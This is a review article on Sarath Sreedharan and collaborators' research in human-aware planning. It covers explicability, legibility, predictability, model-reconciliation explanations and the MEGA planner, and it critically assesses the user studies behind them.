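# Sarath Sreedharan's work on explicable, legible and predictable planning

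## Why an agent's best plan can look wrong to the person watching

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to choose a sequence of actions to reach a goal. For about a decade, some researchers in the field have also studied how a plan looks to a person watching an agent carry it out. They call behaviour explicable when it is close to what the observer expects for the task, legible when it reveals which goal the agent is pursuing, and predictable when the observer can tell what the agent will do next.

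Sarath Sreedharan, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, began working on these questions as a doctoral student in Subbarao Kambhampati's Yochan Lab at Arizona State University. His 2022 dissertation, *Foundations of Human-Aware Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making Problems*, is mainly about how a system should explain its decisions to users who lack its knowledge, reasoning ability or vocabulary. The group calls its wider programme "human-aware AI", meaning agents that plan with a model of the people around them as well as a model of the task. In a 2023 talk, *Human-Aware AI*, Sreedharan described the "inherent asymmetry between the AI system and its users" as a major obstacle to getting the two to work together.

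Almost all of this work is collaborative. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, which collects the lab's results, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) credit their colleague Tathagata Chakraborti as "the driving force behind multiple topics and frameworks" in the book. Most of the definitions and examples below come from two 2019 papers with Chakraborti as first author and Sreedharan as a co-author.

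### What a plan is, and what it costs

The formal starting point is classical planning, the simplest version of the problem, in which every action has a fixed and known result. It describes the world as a list of facts, each true or false, such as "the robot is at the door" and "the passage from the door to the stairwell is clear." An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent can perform it; effects, the facts it makes true or false; and a cost. For example, the robot can move from the door to the stairwell only if it is at the door and the passage is clear. Afterwards, "at the stairwell" is true and "at the door" is false.

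A starting state and a goal complete the description. The goal only has to include the facts that matter. If the task is to photograph a room, any final state in which the robot has the photograph satisfies the goal, wherever the robot is.

A plan is a sequence of actions. To check one, start from the initial state and apply the actions in order. If a state *s* contains all the preconditions of an action *a*, then performing *a* gives

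new state = (*s* minus the facts that *a* deletes) plus the facts that *a* adds.

If an action's precondition is not met, the plan fails at that step. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2019) define the cost of a plan π in a model M, written C(π, M), as the sum of its action costs if π reaches the goal in M and infinity otherwise. An optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest cost.

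The M in that expression is the model, which here means the whole description, including the starting state and goal. A plan has a cost only relative to a model. Changing a single fact in the starting state, such as closing one door, can raise the cost of the same plan from five to infinity.

### Two models of one robot

The robot plans with its own description of the task, called the robot model. The mental model consists of the observer's beliefs about that description, which cover what the robot can do, where it starts and what it is meant to achieve.

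The mental model represents what the observer believes about the robot, and Sreedharan and colleagues describe it as a model of expectation. They treat the observer's view of their own abilities and aims as a separate model. For example, a person who could never squeeze through a gap may still believe that the robot can. The robot can carry out a plan that is valid in the robot model, at least if its designers built that model properly, but it may not be able to carry out a plan that is valid in the mental model.

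The robot represents a person's beliefs as lists of facts and preconditions, though nobody in the group supposes that people really plan this way. It has no direct access to those beliefs, so it works from an estimate. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati concede that the estimate may be wrong, but reply that an agent has nothing else to plan or explain with. Their reply is reasonable, but it means that any promise about how a plan will look to someone is only as reliable as the estimate.

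Suppose the observer expects the robot to follow an optimal plan of the mental model. If the robot doesn't take the observer into account, it follows an optimal plan of the robot model instead. These plans can differ when the models differ, so the robot can do the best thing available to it and still look wrong to the observer. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a toddler who makes an optimal chess move, which baffles an onlooker because of what the onlooker believes about toddlers.

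The people in these papers observe, supervise or command a particular agent on a particular job, and the papers seldom discuss the oversight of AI systems in general. The book does use "robot" for any autonomous agent, including software, but in much of it the human teammate only watches. *Explicability?*, a 2018 preprint of the group's survey of the field by Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, acknowledges that this is a simplification, since in most real settings the person would work alongside the agent or at least adjust to what it does.

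### The commander's map

The main example in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* is a search-and-reconnaissance mission. A robot enters a damaged building that may be too dangerous for people and reports on what is there, while a human commander directs it from outside. The robot's map is up to date, but the commander's was made before the collapse, when falling walls and doors blocked some passages and opened others.

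The commander asks for a picture from a certain spot. Three routes matter:

- The red route is the one the commander expects. On the old map the way from point p1 to point p8 is clear. In the building, rubble blocks it.
- The green route runs through p6, p7 and p5. The collapse opened this way, so the old map does not show it. It is the robot's cheapest route.
- The blue route uses a corridor between p2 and p3. There is rubble here too, but the robot can clear it, at a considerable cost, and then go on.

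The red plan is optimal in the mental model, but its cost is by definition infinite in the robot model, because the move from p1 to p8 has a precondition that no longer holds. The green plan is optimal in the robot model but has infinite cost in the mental model, where the passages it needs do not exist. The commander and the robot therefore each favour a plan that is impossible in the other's model. Only the blue route is a compromise, and it requires extra work from the robot.

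From the command post, the commander sees the robot set off towards p6, where the commander's map shows no way through to the target. The robot might have a better map or a broken sensor, and the first few metres of movement look the same in both cases. It could report every change in the building as it finds it, but the commander may be busy running the whole operation, and Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati count information overload as a separate drawback.

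### When the expected plan works but wastes effort

In the search-and-rescue case, the two models disagree about the starting state. They can also disagree about the actions, and then the plan the observer expects may be possible but wasteful. The same paper gives an example adapted from a standard test problem about a Mars rover. After an update, the rover can carry rock and soil samples together, so it no longer has to empty its store before picking up a new one. The observer is a Martian who learned the rover's habits by spying on it from a cave. The Martian's model is out of date, and it was too cautious even before the update. For example, the Martian believes the rover must transmit both soil and rock data from a place before it can take an image there.

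Suppose the rover needs an image of some objective. Once it has reached a point with a view, it only needs to take the picture. In the plan that fits the Martian's expectations, the rover first samples the soil, sends the soil data, drops the sample, samples the rock, and sends the rock data. The rover can perform all six actions, but the first five serve only to make its behavior look normal.

A second test problem in the paper has a robot bartender with two hands. Onlookers assume that it needs one hand free to fill or refill a glass, so they expect it to keep putting things down, but it can hold the glass and the shaker throughout. Software users face the same kind of mismatch when an update changes a program and they still expect it to work the old way.

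The two models can also contain different goals, and the observer and the agent can differ in their ability to reason. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explicability?*, the published version of the survey, that a person with every fact right may still fail to find the optimal plan and so expect a different one. They found surprisingly little research on this. Almost all the work they reviewed assumed a perfectly rational observer, which is a large assumption for any task with more than a few steps.

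An agent that can foresee the mismatch can either act as the observer expects or do what is best in its own model and explain why. Both options depend on an estimate of the observer's mental model, and the difficulty of getting that estimate separates this research from earlier work on robot motion.

### Why tasks are harder than movements

Much of the vocabulary comes from robotics. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) studied how a robot should move when a human collaborator is watching. They argued that moving as expected and making its intention clear are different aims that often conflict. To describe expected motion precisely, they modeled the observer's expectations using the principle of rational action from psychology, which holds that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently and extend the same expectation to robots.

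For a moving hand it is fairly easy to say what "efficiently" means. In a doctoral thesis of 2015, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan represents the observer's expectation as a cost on trajectories, with lower cost for more efficient motion. The running example is

C[ξ] = ½ ∫ ‖ξ̇‖² dt,

where ξ is the trajectory and ξ̇ its velocity. The trajectory that minimises this cost has zero acceleration, so it is a straight line at constant speed. That one formula is the whole mental model, and a designer can write it down without consulting a single observer.

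This default is only an approximation, even for motion. When Dragan and colleagues tested their measures on people, they found that different people expected the same two-armed robot, HERB, to move in different ways. If an observer demonstrates the motion they expect, the robot can infer a better cost function from it, but according to the thesis, this method becomes intractable for robots with many joints. The 2019 survey makes a similar exception for complicated arm movements. One of its illustrations shows how the default can mislead in a simple grid. A robot with an arm sticking out takes a detour because the arm might hit a wall, while the observer, who has not thought about the arm, expects the robot to go straight to the goal.

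Still, "people expect short paths" is a decent first guess for motion, and Chakraborti and colleagues argue that task planning has no equivalent. In the rover example, the Martian may well prefer short plans too, but we could know that without knowing whether the Martian thinks a photograph requires a soil sample first. The expected plan depends entirely on such beliefs about what each action needs and does, which vary with the task and with the person's experience of the machine.

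Someone has to write down the observer's mental model, or the agent has to learn it. The survey describes two attempts at learning from human feedback. In the first, published in 2017 by Yu Zhang with Sreedharan and others, people labeled the actions in a plan using a fixed scheme, and the system learned from the labels which plans would make sense to them. In the second, Anagha Kulkarni and colleagues used feedback to learn how far a plan is from the expected one, building on existing measures of the distance between plans. With either approach, the designer doesn't have to spell out what people believe. But both pool many people's answers, and Chakraborti and colleagues doubt that a model learned from a crowd will work for one individual, because expectations about tasks can differ widely. For example, a commander with twenty years of experience and a new recruit may not find the same plan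 odd.

Chakraborti and colleagues raise a further problem with the data in their 2018 preprint, which is that it is hard to tell what people expect a machine to do from what they would like it to do. A household robot that does not vacuum while the residents are asleep may be respecting a preference for quiet or matching a belief that nobody would build a robot to vacuum at night. The difference may not matter for the planning algorithm, but it matters when an experimenter asks people to mark which plans they expected, because some will mark the plans they preferred. Chakraborti and colleagues single out the experiments by Zhang and by Kulkarni as noticeably open to this error. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Chakraborti were co-authors of that work.

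## Explicability, legibility and predictability told apart

By 2018, researchers had published algorithms for "explicable", "legible", "predictable" and "transparent" planning but did not agree on what the words meant. Dragan calls a motion predictable when it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, which is close to what the Arizona State group calls explicable. In *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (2017), Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues gave "predictability" another meaning and compared it to Dragan's legibility. Another group used "transparent" planning to mean legible planning.

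Chakraborti and colleagues, including Sreedharan as one of five authors, wrote their 2019 survey to sort out how explicability, legibility and predictability differ. They describe every case using the agent's robot model, the observer's mental model and an observation model, which determines what the observer sees of each action and the state it leads to. If a camera covers only one corridor, for instance, everything the robot does elsewhere looks the same to the observer.

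The last factor is the observer's computing ability, meaning which plans they can work out and would accept as solutions. One observer accepts only optimal plans, another accepts any plan that is good enough, and a third accepts any plan that would work. Two people with identical beliefs about a robot can therefore disagree about whether a ten-step plan is a solution when an eight-step plan exists.

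### Three conditions on sets

Suppose the agent has carried out the first part of a plan and the observer has seen observations *o*. Let E(*o*) be the set of complete plans that fit *o* and that the observer would accept as ways to reach the goal in the mental model. In slightly simplified notation, the survey's definitions are:

- **Explicable:** the agent can still reach its goal in the robot model, and E(*o*) contains at least one plan.
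- **Predictable:** the same holds, and E(*o*) contains as few plans as possible, ideally one.
- **Legible:** the observer has a list of candidate goals. Let Γ(*o*) be the candidates for which at least one acceptable plan fits *o*. The agent can still reach its own goal in the robot model, and Γ(*o*) is as small as possible.

All three come in degrees. If no plan that works for the robot is in the observer's set, a plan close to that set is still more explicable than one far from it. The first condition requires only one acceptable continuation. To model a more pessimistic observer, Chakraborti and colleagues suggest requiring every possible continuation to be acceptable.

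These conditions don't require the observer to be right about the goal. An agent could be pursuing something else and achieve the expected goal along the way, and its behaviour would still count as explicable. Even for legibility, the agent's real goal need not be on the observer's list, as long as it corresponds in some way to a goal that is. The 2018 preprint defined explicability relative to "a known goal". The published version widened this to the goal or planning problem, which also covers the observer's beliefs about actions and the starting state.

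### Three small grids

The survey illustrates each property with a picture of an agent that crosses a grid and cannot move backwards. In the predictability picture, the observer knows the goal and there are three routes to it, all optimal in the mental model. An observer who expects an optimal plan would accept any of them, so all three are explicable, and E(*o*) contains three plans before the agent moves. The first step of the green route rules out the other two. The two red routes are unpredictable at first because they share a first step, and the observer can't tell which one the agent is following until the second step.

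The explicability picture gives the opposite case, in which the robot with the protruding arm takes a detour that its observer finds odd. After the first step of the detour, only one way to the goal remains, so the plan becomes predictable. It is still inexplicable as a whole, because the route is longer than it needed to be in the mental model.

The formal condition for predictability includes explicability, so on a strict reading the detour fails it. The detour counts as predictable only if the observer sets aside whether the agent was efficient from the start and considers only what it can do from here. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this by requiring a predictable plan to be explicable before the agent moves, but not necessarily afterwards. They also acknowledge that it is unclear how to model an observer who no longer believes the agent is rational.

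The same counting explains why Dragan needed only one word for both properties. If the observer expects a straight reach at constant speed, E(*o*) contains exactly one motion before the hand moves, so the explicable motion is also the predictable one. In task planning, actions can often be done in many equally good orders, and then a plan can be explicable without being predictable.

In the legibility picture, the observer doesn't know which of three possible goals the agent has. The start of the red route is consistent with all three, while the first move of the green route reveals the goal. An agent may have to take a roundabout route to reveal its goal early, and that route might seem strange to someone who already knew the goal. When the survey appeared, its authors knew of no work that dealt with an observer who was unsure of both the goal and the plan.

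### Judging a plan during and after execution

A plan that looks wrong halfway through can look fine at the end, or the other way round, because the observer may have failed to think of a good continuation or may have revised their beliefs while watching. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, give the example of a car that turns left into a parking space, parks, and then switches on its left indicator. Other drivers would find the first two actions normal and the third baffling. The explicability score of an unfinished plan is therefore a poor guide to its final score, so their planner keeps searching after it finds one solution, up to a cost limit.

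Explicability applies both during and after execution, because the observer can still ask afterwards whether the whole plan was what they would have expected. Predictability applies only during execution, since nothing is left to predict at the end. Legibility is also mostly useful during execution, since the final state usually reveals the goal. But goals are incomplete descriptions of states, so one final state can satisfy several of them. If a robot ends up in the kitchen with a cup, it may have wanted the cup or only wanted to be in the kitchen, and a legible plan would have helped the observer tell which.

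### Measuring explicability when the mental model is missing

To compute E(*o*), a planner needs the mental model. Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to do without it. Ideally, they argue, the agent should minimise

cost of the plan + α × distance between the plan and the one the person expects,

where α sets how much the person's expectation counts. Since the expected plan depends on the hidden mental model, they replaced the distance with something people can report. They assumed that people understand behaviour by assigning each action to a larger task, such as "collect", "store" or "observe". A person goes through the plan one action at a time and names the task that each action serves, or leaves it blank. The share of actions with a label is the plan's explicability score. The person also names the task they expect next, and the predictability score is roughly the share of actions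 at which that guess was right. From such examples, a statistical model for labelling sequences learns to label new plans.

They tested the method with a real robot that built towers from light and heavy blocks. The blocks looked identical to people, but the robot could tell them apart, and lifting a heavy one took more effort. In one problem, the plan that took the least effort left the heavy block where it stood and stacked the two light ones on top. The more explicable plan moved the heavy block as well.

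The training set had only 23 distinct problems. Thirteen people watched videos of two plans for each of eight new problems and labelled the actions. The average explicability score was 0.98 for the new method's plans and 0.78 for the optimal plans, and the participants' overall ratings out of ten were 9.65 and 6.92. These differences are large, but the researchers had picked test problems in which the optimal plan was likely to look odd. The standard for explicability was also easy to meet, because the only label was "building tower" and an action counted as explicable if it looked like part of building a tower.

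Chakraborti and colleagues object that labelling confuses explicability with predictability, because a person may be able to name a task for every action in a plan they did not expect. An example from the original paper supports their objection. A rover picks up a resource near a storage area, and the observer expects it to store the resource next. When it drives off in another direction, the observer decides that it must be going to observe something. The action gets the label "observe" and counts as explicable, although the observer had predicted something else, because the score measures whether people can make sense of an action after seeing it.

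The confusion also affects how far the robot experiment's results generalize. Zhang and colleagues tested only explicability on people and expected the result to carry over to predictability because the two scores are correlated by definition. That may be true of their scores, but it doesn't hold under the survey's definitions, by which the red routes in the grid are perfectly explicable but still hard for the observer to predict.

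Kulkarni and colleagues, a group that did not include Sreedharan, kept closer to the idea of an expected plan. They did write down a mental model, and what they learned from people was how far a plan can stray from the expected one before it looks wrong. They combined three existing measures of the distance between two plans. The simplest compares the sets of actions A and B in the two plans:

action distance = 1 − (number of actions in both A and B) / (number of actions in A or B).

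The first measure is zero when both plans use the same actions, in any order. The second compares causal links, where one action produces a fact that the next one needs. The third compares the states the two plans pass through, step by step, and counts every extra step in the longer plan as a complete mismatch.

Twenty licensed drivers marked each action in a set of plans for a simulated self-driving car as explicable or not. They also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave, and the designers built the mental model from the majority answers, leaving out two questions that split the drivers. A regression model trained to predict the drivers' scores from the three distances accounted for about 90% of the variation. The figure for a delivery robot was 75%.

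One of their examples shows why action distance isn't enough. A car that drifts into the next lane and then signals performs the same actions as one that signals first. The action distance between the two plans is therefore zero, even though they pass through different states and every driver would notice the difference.

In all 13 new driving problems, ten test subjects scored the explicable plan higher than the most efficient plan, even though the explicable plan was less efficient in seven of them. The delivery robot lost more efficiency, because it had to make separate trips to look sensible when it could have carried a drink and an electronic device on the same tray. These results are better evidence about expectations than the labelling scores, but they depend on designers being able to write down what people believe. That is easier for driving, which has familiar norms, than for a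 job nobody has watched a robot do.

### What helps a person working alongside a robot

In most of these experiments people only watched the robot, but in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had people work with it. Eighteen participants filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the ingredients from bins of the matching colour. Everyone worked with three kinds of motion, in varying order. "Functional" motion merely reached the cup without hitting anything, "predictable" motion reached it efficiently, and legible motion swung wide to show which cup was the target. In the terms used here, the "predictable" motion is the explicable one, because it is what people expect when they know the goal.

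When two cups stood close together, participants identified the right cup in 33% less time with legible motion than with efficient motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. When the cups were far apart, there was no difference because an efficient reach was already clear enough. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible motion overall.

Total task time was slightly shorter with legible motion, but the difference was not statistically significant. Videos showed some participants working out early which cup the robot was reaching for, then looking back at the robot to check. With 18 people and one tabletop task, a small difference would have been hard to detect.

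The participants also tended to rate the legible motion as more expected, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In an online follow-up, 16 people compared the two motions without having to guess a goal, and about 70% said they expected the efficient one. Dragan and colleagues conclude that people who need to infer a robot's intention come to see whichever motion helps them as the natural one. This is a problem for any experiment that measures explicability by asking people afterwards whether the behaviour matched their expectations, because their answers may reflect how useful they found it.

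Chakraborti and colleagues cite the study as evidence that legibility is more desirable in collaboration. They suggest this is because an agent that is merely predictable can leave its partner little room to plan around it.

### Hiding a goal or a plan

The second half of the survey reverses these conditions. An agent hides its goal by making Γ(*o*) as large as possible, and hides its plan by doing the same with E(*o*). A private plan leaves several goals possible, often at least some fixed number. A secure plan must also do this against an adversary who reruns the planning algorithm with each candidate goal, so the algorithm has to produce the same observations whichever goal is real. A private plan can fail to be secure if the algorithm would have behaved differently for a decoy goal. Chakraborti and colleagues found that almost none of this work considers an observer with false beliefs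 about what the agent can do. The observers in it are limited mainly in what they can see or compute.

The survey's text and one of its figures swap the terms "simulation" and "dissimulation", though its table uses them correctly. The survey credits the distinction to Masters and Sardina's *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017), which imagines a convoy taking a VIP to one of five destinations while an assassin's controller watches. In that paper, simulation means showing the false, so that some wrong destination looks more likely than the real one. Dissimulation means hiding the real, so that the true destination looks no more likely than some other. Deception, as the paper defines it, always involves dissimulation and may also involve simulation.

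### Legible planning beyond the robot arm

Most early work on legibility concerned the movement of robot arms. Later researchers extended it to other kinds of planning. For example, *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2020) deals with actions whose results are uncertain. Persiani (2022) proposed a way to make an agent's learned behaviour more legible without changing the learning algorithm.

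For ordinary task planning, Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2021), start with an existing planner that can generate many different plans for one goal. The method scores each plan after every step by how strongly the actions so far point to the true goal rather than the other candidates. To judge that, it compares two costs for each candidate goal:

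R = cost of the cheapest plan / cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions.

If R is 1, the actions so far are an efficient start towards that goal. A lower R means the actions make less sense for that goal. The method converts these ratios into probabilities, averages the scores over the whole plan, subtracts a penalty for length, and picks the plan with the highest result.

They tested the method on nine standard planning problems, with four candidate goals each. When it selected from 200 plans with no penalty for length, the chosen plan scored 1.54 times as high on legibility as the optimal plan, on average, and was about twice as long. With a moderate penalty, the chosen plan scored 1.16 times as high and was 1.36 times as long. With a strong penalty, both the legibility gain and the extra length nearly disappeared.

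Results varied widely between problems, which the averages don't show. When the simulated observer saw every action in full and there was no penalty, legibility roughly tripled in a delivery problem, and the plan was about three times as long. In a block-stacking problem, legibility rose 2.4-fold, but the plan was more than six times as long. In a network-intrusion problem, legibility did not rise. Some of the longest plans contained loops, in which the agent repeated actions that pointed to its goal. This repetition raises the legibility score, but it's doubtful that a person watching would find it clear. Persiani and Hellström leave tests with people to future work.

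The simulated observers in these tests had incomplete information about the actions, but no false beliefs. The method also assumes that every plan the robot can make has a valid counterpart in the mental model, which is not true in the case of the commander with the outdated map.

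## Acting as expected or explaining: how an agent can trade one for the other

The robot in the damaged building cannot take the route the commander expects, because rubble blocks it. Whichever route it takes instead, it will have to explain something to the commander, though a less efficient route might require less explanation.

### Explaining by correcting the mental model

Earlier planning systems mostly explained a plan by showing that it was right in the system's own model. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, called this a soliloquy, since it means little to an observer whose model is different. They proposed that an explanation should correct the observer's mental model until the plan makes sense in it, which they named model reconciliation.

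An explanation E is a set of changes to the mental model M_h, each of which brings one detail into line with the robot model. A change can add or remove a fact in the starting state, a precondition or effect of an action, or part of the goal. E explains the plan π if

C(π, M_h + E) = the lowest cost of any plan in M_h + E.

An observer who has heard the explanation E will not find a better plan. The robot can leave out any difference between the models that doesn't affect whether the observer can find one. The shortest E that works for a given plan is that plan's minimally complete explanation. If the plan is optimal in the robot's model, such an explanation exists, because correcting every difference would make the two models identical.

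To explain the green route, the robot has to make three corrections to the commander's map: the paths from p6 to p7 and from p7 to p5 are clear, and the path from p1 to p8 is blocked. The first two show that the green route is possible. The third rules out the red route, which would otherwise still look better to the commander. A robot that only justified its own choice would leave out the third correction, and the commander would still wonder what was wrong with the red route.

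The two sides might also need to agree on things other than optimality, such as whether a plan will work at all. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) describes the same process for any property of a decision.

### Choosing the plan and the explanation together

The 2017 method starts from a finished plan and looks for the shortest explanation of it. But another plan of the same cost might need fewer corrections, and a slightly more expensive one might need hardly any. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati therefore let the planner choose both at once. Their planner is called MEGA, for Multi-model Explanation Generation Algorithm. It considers plans that work in the robot model and are optimal in the corrected mental model, and picks the plan and explanation that minimise

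|E| + α × (C(π, M_R) − C*),

where |E| is the number of corrections, M_R is the robot model and C* is the cost of the robot's cheapest plan. The designer sets α, the weight on wasted effort. The number of corrections stands in for the cost of sending the explanation as well as the work of understanding it.

MEGA searches through versions of the mental model, starting with the uncorrected one and an empty explanation. For each version, it finds the optimal plans, picks the one that takes the robot the least effort, and computes the score. It then creates new versions by making one more correction, either removing a false belief or adding a missing one. The search stops at a version whose optimal plan is also optimal for the robot, since further corrections would lengthen the explanation without saving any effort. MEGA returns the plan and explanation with the best score. The order of the search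 doesn't depend on α, so the robot can search once and rescore the results later, for instance if its radio link improves.

When α is zero, wasted effort costs nothing and MEGA returns the plan that needs the least explanation, which is the most explicable plan available. When α is at least as large as the number of differences between the models, MEGA returns the robot's cheapest plan with the shortest explanation that any such plan allows. (This second guarantee needs every departure from the cheapest plan to cost at least one unit.)

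In the damaged building, a robot with a low α takes the blue route, where it has to clear rubble. With a high α, it takes the green route and sends all three corrections. On the blue route it still has to send one correction, which is given in an early version of the paper, *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (2017), as the way from p1 to p8 no longer being clear. Even the most explicable plan therefore needs some explanation. Earlier methods for explicable planning could not provide one, and could only get as close as possible to the expected plan.

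The single correction is true, but it leaves the commander unaware of the green route, so the blue route wrongly appears to be the best one in the building. MEGA keeps explanations short by making the plan optimal in the observer's corrected model, which may still be wrong about what the robot could have done.

### What the weight does to the choice

The averages from the search-and-rescue experiments show how the choice of plan depends on α. The calculation below, which is not in the paper, applies MEGA's objective to those published averages. The paper's table has a dash for the explicable plan's explanation length, which the calculation treats as zero.

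| Plan | Corrections | Plan cost | Extra cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 | 3 | 1 + 3α |
| Explicable | 0 | 16 | 10.5 | 10.5α |

The explicable plan has the lowest score when 10.5α is less than 1 + 3α, which is when α is below about 0.13. The balanced plan scores lowest from there up to α = 0.5, where 1 + 3α reaches 2.5, and the optimal plan scores lowest above that. To save one correction, the robot would accept up to two units of extra cost at α = 0.5 and about seven and a half at α = 0.13.

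These thresholds are only illustrative, because the three averages come from different sets of problems (124 for the optimal plans, 25 for the balanced plans and 40 for the explicable ones). On a particular map, the balanced plan might be the best choice over a much wider range of α, or for no value of α.

### How people responded

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati also tested the trade-off on 27 people, who played the commander in a game. Each saw 12 maps with a plan drawn on them and had to judge whether the plan was optimal, knowing that the robot's map might be different. A correct answer earned 50 points and a wrong one lost 20. Participants could give up 5 points for an explanation, which came as changes to their map. To discourage guessing, the researchers threatened a 400-point penalty for approving an impossible plan, although the set contained none.

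As expected, participants asked for explanations much less often when the plan was explicable. Balanced plans need shorter explanations than the robot's optimal plans, but participants requested explanations about equally often for both, since both look suboptimal on an uncorrected map.

This comparison rests on very few responses. The paper reports 382 in total (27 people with 12 maps each would give 324), but the comparison uses only the two maps that had both a balanced and an explicable version. Those maps produced 54 responses, of which 13 were to explicable plans and 12 to balanced ones. Almost a third of the responses to explicable plans, or about four of 13, were requests for an explanation, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 60%. A sample this small can reveal a large difference, such as the one between explicable plans and the rest, but it can't establish that people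 treat balanced and optimal plans alike, because a dozen responses could easily miss a real difference.

Those four or so requests concerned plans that were already the best on the participant's own map. The game rewarded caution, which probably explains some of them. Participants also did not ask for an explanation in 20 to 25% of the cases where the plan was suboptimal on their map, most likely because they hadn't noticed. MEGA assumes the observer can find the optimal plan as well as the robot can, but these participants often could not, even with a map in front of them.

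People also seemed to fall into two groups, those who readily asked for explanations and those who didn't. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a robot should learn a separate α for each person.

### When the robot is wrong about the observer

MEGA also assumes that the robot knows the mental model. Vasileiou and Yeoh (2023), in *PLEASE*, object that in practice the agent is likely to be quite uncertain about it. The objection matters more when the explanation is short, because the robot then depends more on being right about what it can leave out. Suppose the commander wrongly believes that the robot cannot clear the rubble on the blue route, and the robot doesn't know this. After the robot sends its single correction, the blue route still looks impossible to the commander.

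Chakraborti and colleagues reply that an agent has only its estimate to go on, but they also point to methods for learning mental models and for planning with several possible ones at once. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues went further and looked for ways to produce such explanations without an explicit model of the user. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) gives the observer a probabilistic model and looks for explanations that make what is being explained more probable to them. With either approach, the robot no longer has to treat a guess as a fact, but it loses the guarantee that the plan will look optimal after the explanation, since that guarantee depended on knowing the mental model exactly.

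### Explanations as steps in the plan

MEGA is slow because every version of the mental model is a new planning problem. With two differences between the models there are at most four versions, and with ten there are up to 1,024. In one problem with the bartender robot, the computing time rose from 19 seconds with two differences to 164 seconds with seven and 5,576 seconds, about an hour and a half, with ten. In a rover problem, it rose from just over one second to 144. The robot does this work before it acts, so the observer doesn't have to wait after asking a question. But in a rescue, the robot may not have an hour and a half before it sets off.

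These times are for a simplified version of MEGA that checks only one optimal plan for each version of the mental model. It can miss a balanced plan that the full algorithm would find, so it doesn't guarantee the shortest explanation.

In *Expectation-Aware Planning*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019) treat each correction as an action, which avoids the search through models. Telling the commander about a blocked corridor becomes a step in the plan, with its own cost, alongside moving and clearing rubble. An ordinary planner can then decide what to do and what to say in one search.

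To make this work, they translate the two models into one larger planning problem. For every fact p, the new problem also contains the fact "the observer believes p". For every difference between the models, it contains a switch that records whether the robot has explained that difference. Take a robot that can move from p1 to p2 only if the path is clear, and an observer who thinks it can drive through debris. In the combined problem, the robot can make the move if

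- it is at p1 and the path is clear,
- the observer believes that it is at p1, and
- the observer believes that the path is clear, if the robot has explained that it needs a clear path.

An explanatory action corrects the observer's mental model. Each ordinary action changes both the state of the world and the observer's beliefs about it, so a finished plan works in both the robot model and the corrected mental model.

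This translation also lets the robot explain by acting, which MEGA can't do. If the observer sees the robot open a door, they learn that the door was unlocked without being told. In one example, ordinary moves cost 10. When an explanation costs 1, the robot takes its lowest-cost route and explains two facts about the map. When an explanation costs 100, the robot instead goes through a door that the observer believes is locked. It still has to explain that a corridor is blocked, but opening the door corrects the observer's other mistake.

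Sreedharan and colleagues prove that finding a valid plan of this kind is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Classical planning is also PSPACE-complete, so by this measure keeping track of the observer's beliefs doesn't make planning harder.

The theorem covers only whether the observer would accept a plan as possible, not whether they would accept it as the best available. In the main example, one explanation makes the robot's route look possible, but the commander would still prefer another route that is actually blocked. The planner therefore tests whether each candidate plan is optimal in the corrected mental model, and each test can mean solving another planning problem.

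They compared the new method with the simplified MEGA on 75 problems from five standard sets. The new method solved 39 and MEGA solved 22. The gap was widest in an elevator-scheduling set, where the new method solved all 15 problems and MEGA solved one. MEGA solved six problems and the new method five in a set about a robot with grippers, but this set had among the fewest differences between the models. The running times are harder to interpret because the paper sets a limit of 30 minutes per problem, yet some of the averages are close to an hour.

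*Planning with mental models* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) combined the two lines of work into a single account. It keeps MEGA's trade-off between explanation and extra cost but expresses the solutions as self-explaining plans, so the agent can find the best trade-off faster, without searching through the differences between the models. The examples are again two standard planning problems and a search-and-reconnaissance robot.

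### When people want an explanation, and of what

The trade-off rests on the idea that people want explanations mainly for behaviour they did not expect. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) tested this in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* by surveying 33 people, who read about a kitchen robot doing odd things. For example, a user asks it to load the cups from the table into the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first, without the cups. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that someone wanted an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). The participants all came from academic institutions and saw only text and a picture, but the effect is large and in the direction assumed in MEGA.

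The survey also gives some support to short explanations, as long as they contain the right facts. Explanations that gave only the key circumstances behind an action were rated 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness. The rating fell to 4.1 when the explanation also listed a redundant action, and a long list of the robot's beliefs got 3.9. But an explanation that only named the action or the overall goal got about 1.5. In the dishwasher case, the useful fact is that the robot can't open the door with its hands full, which in model reconciliation is one missing precondition.

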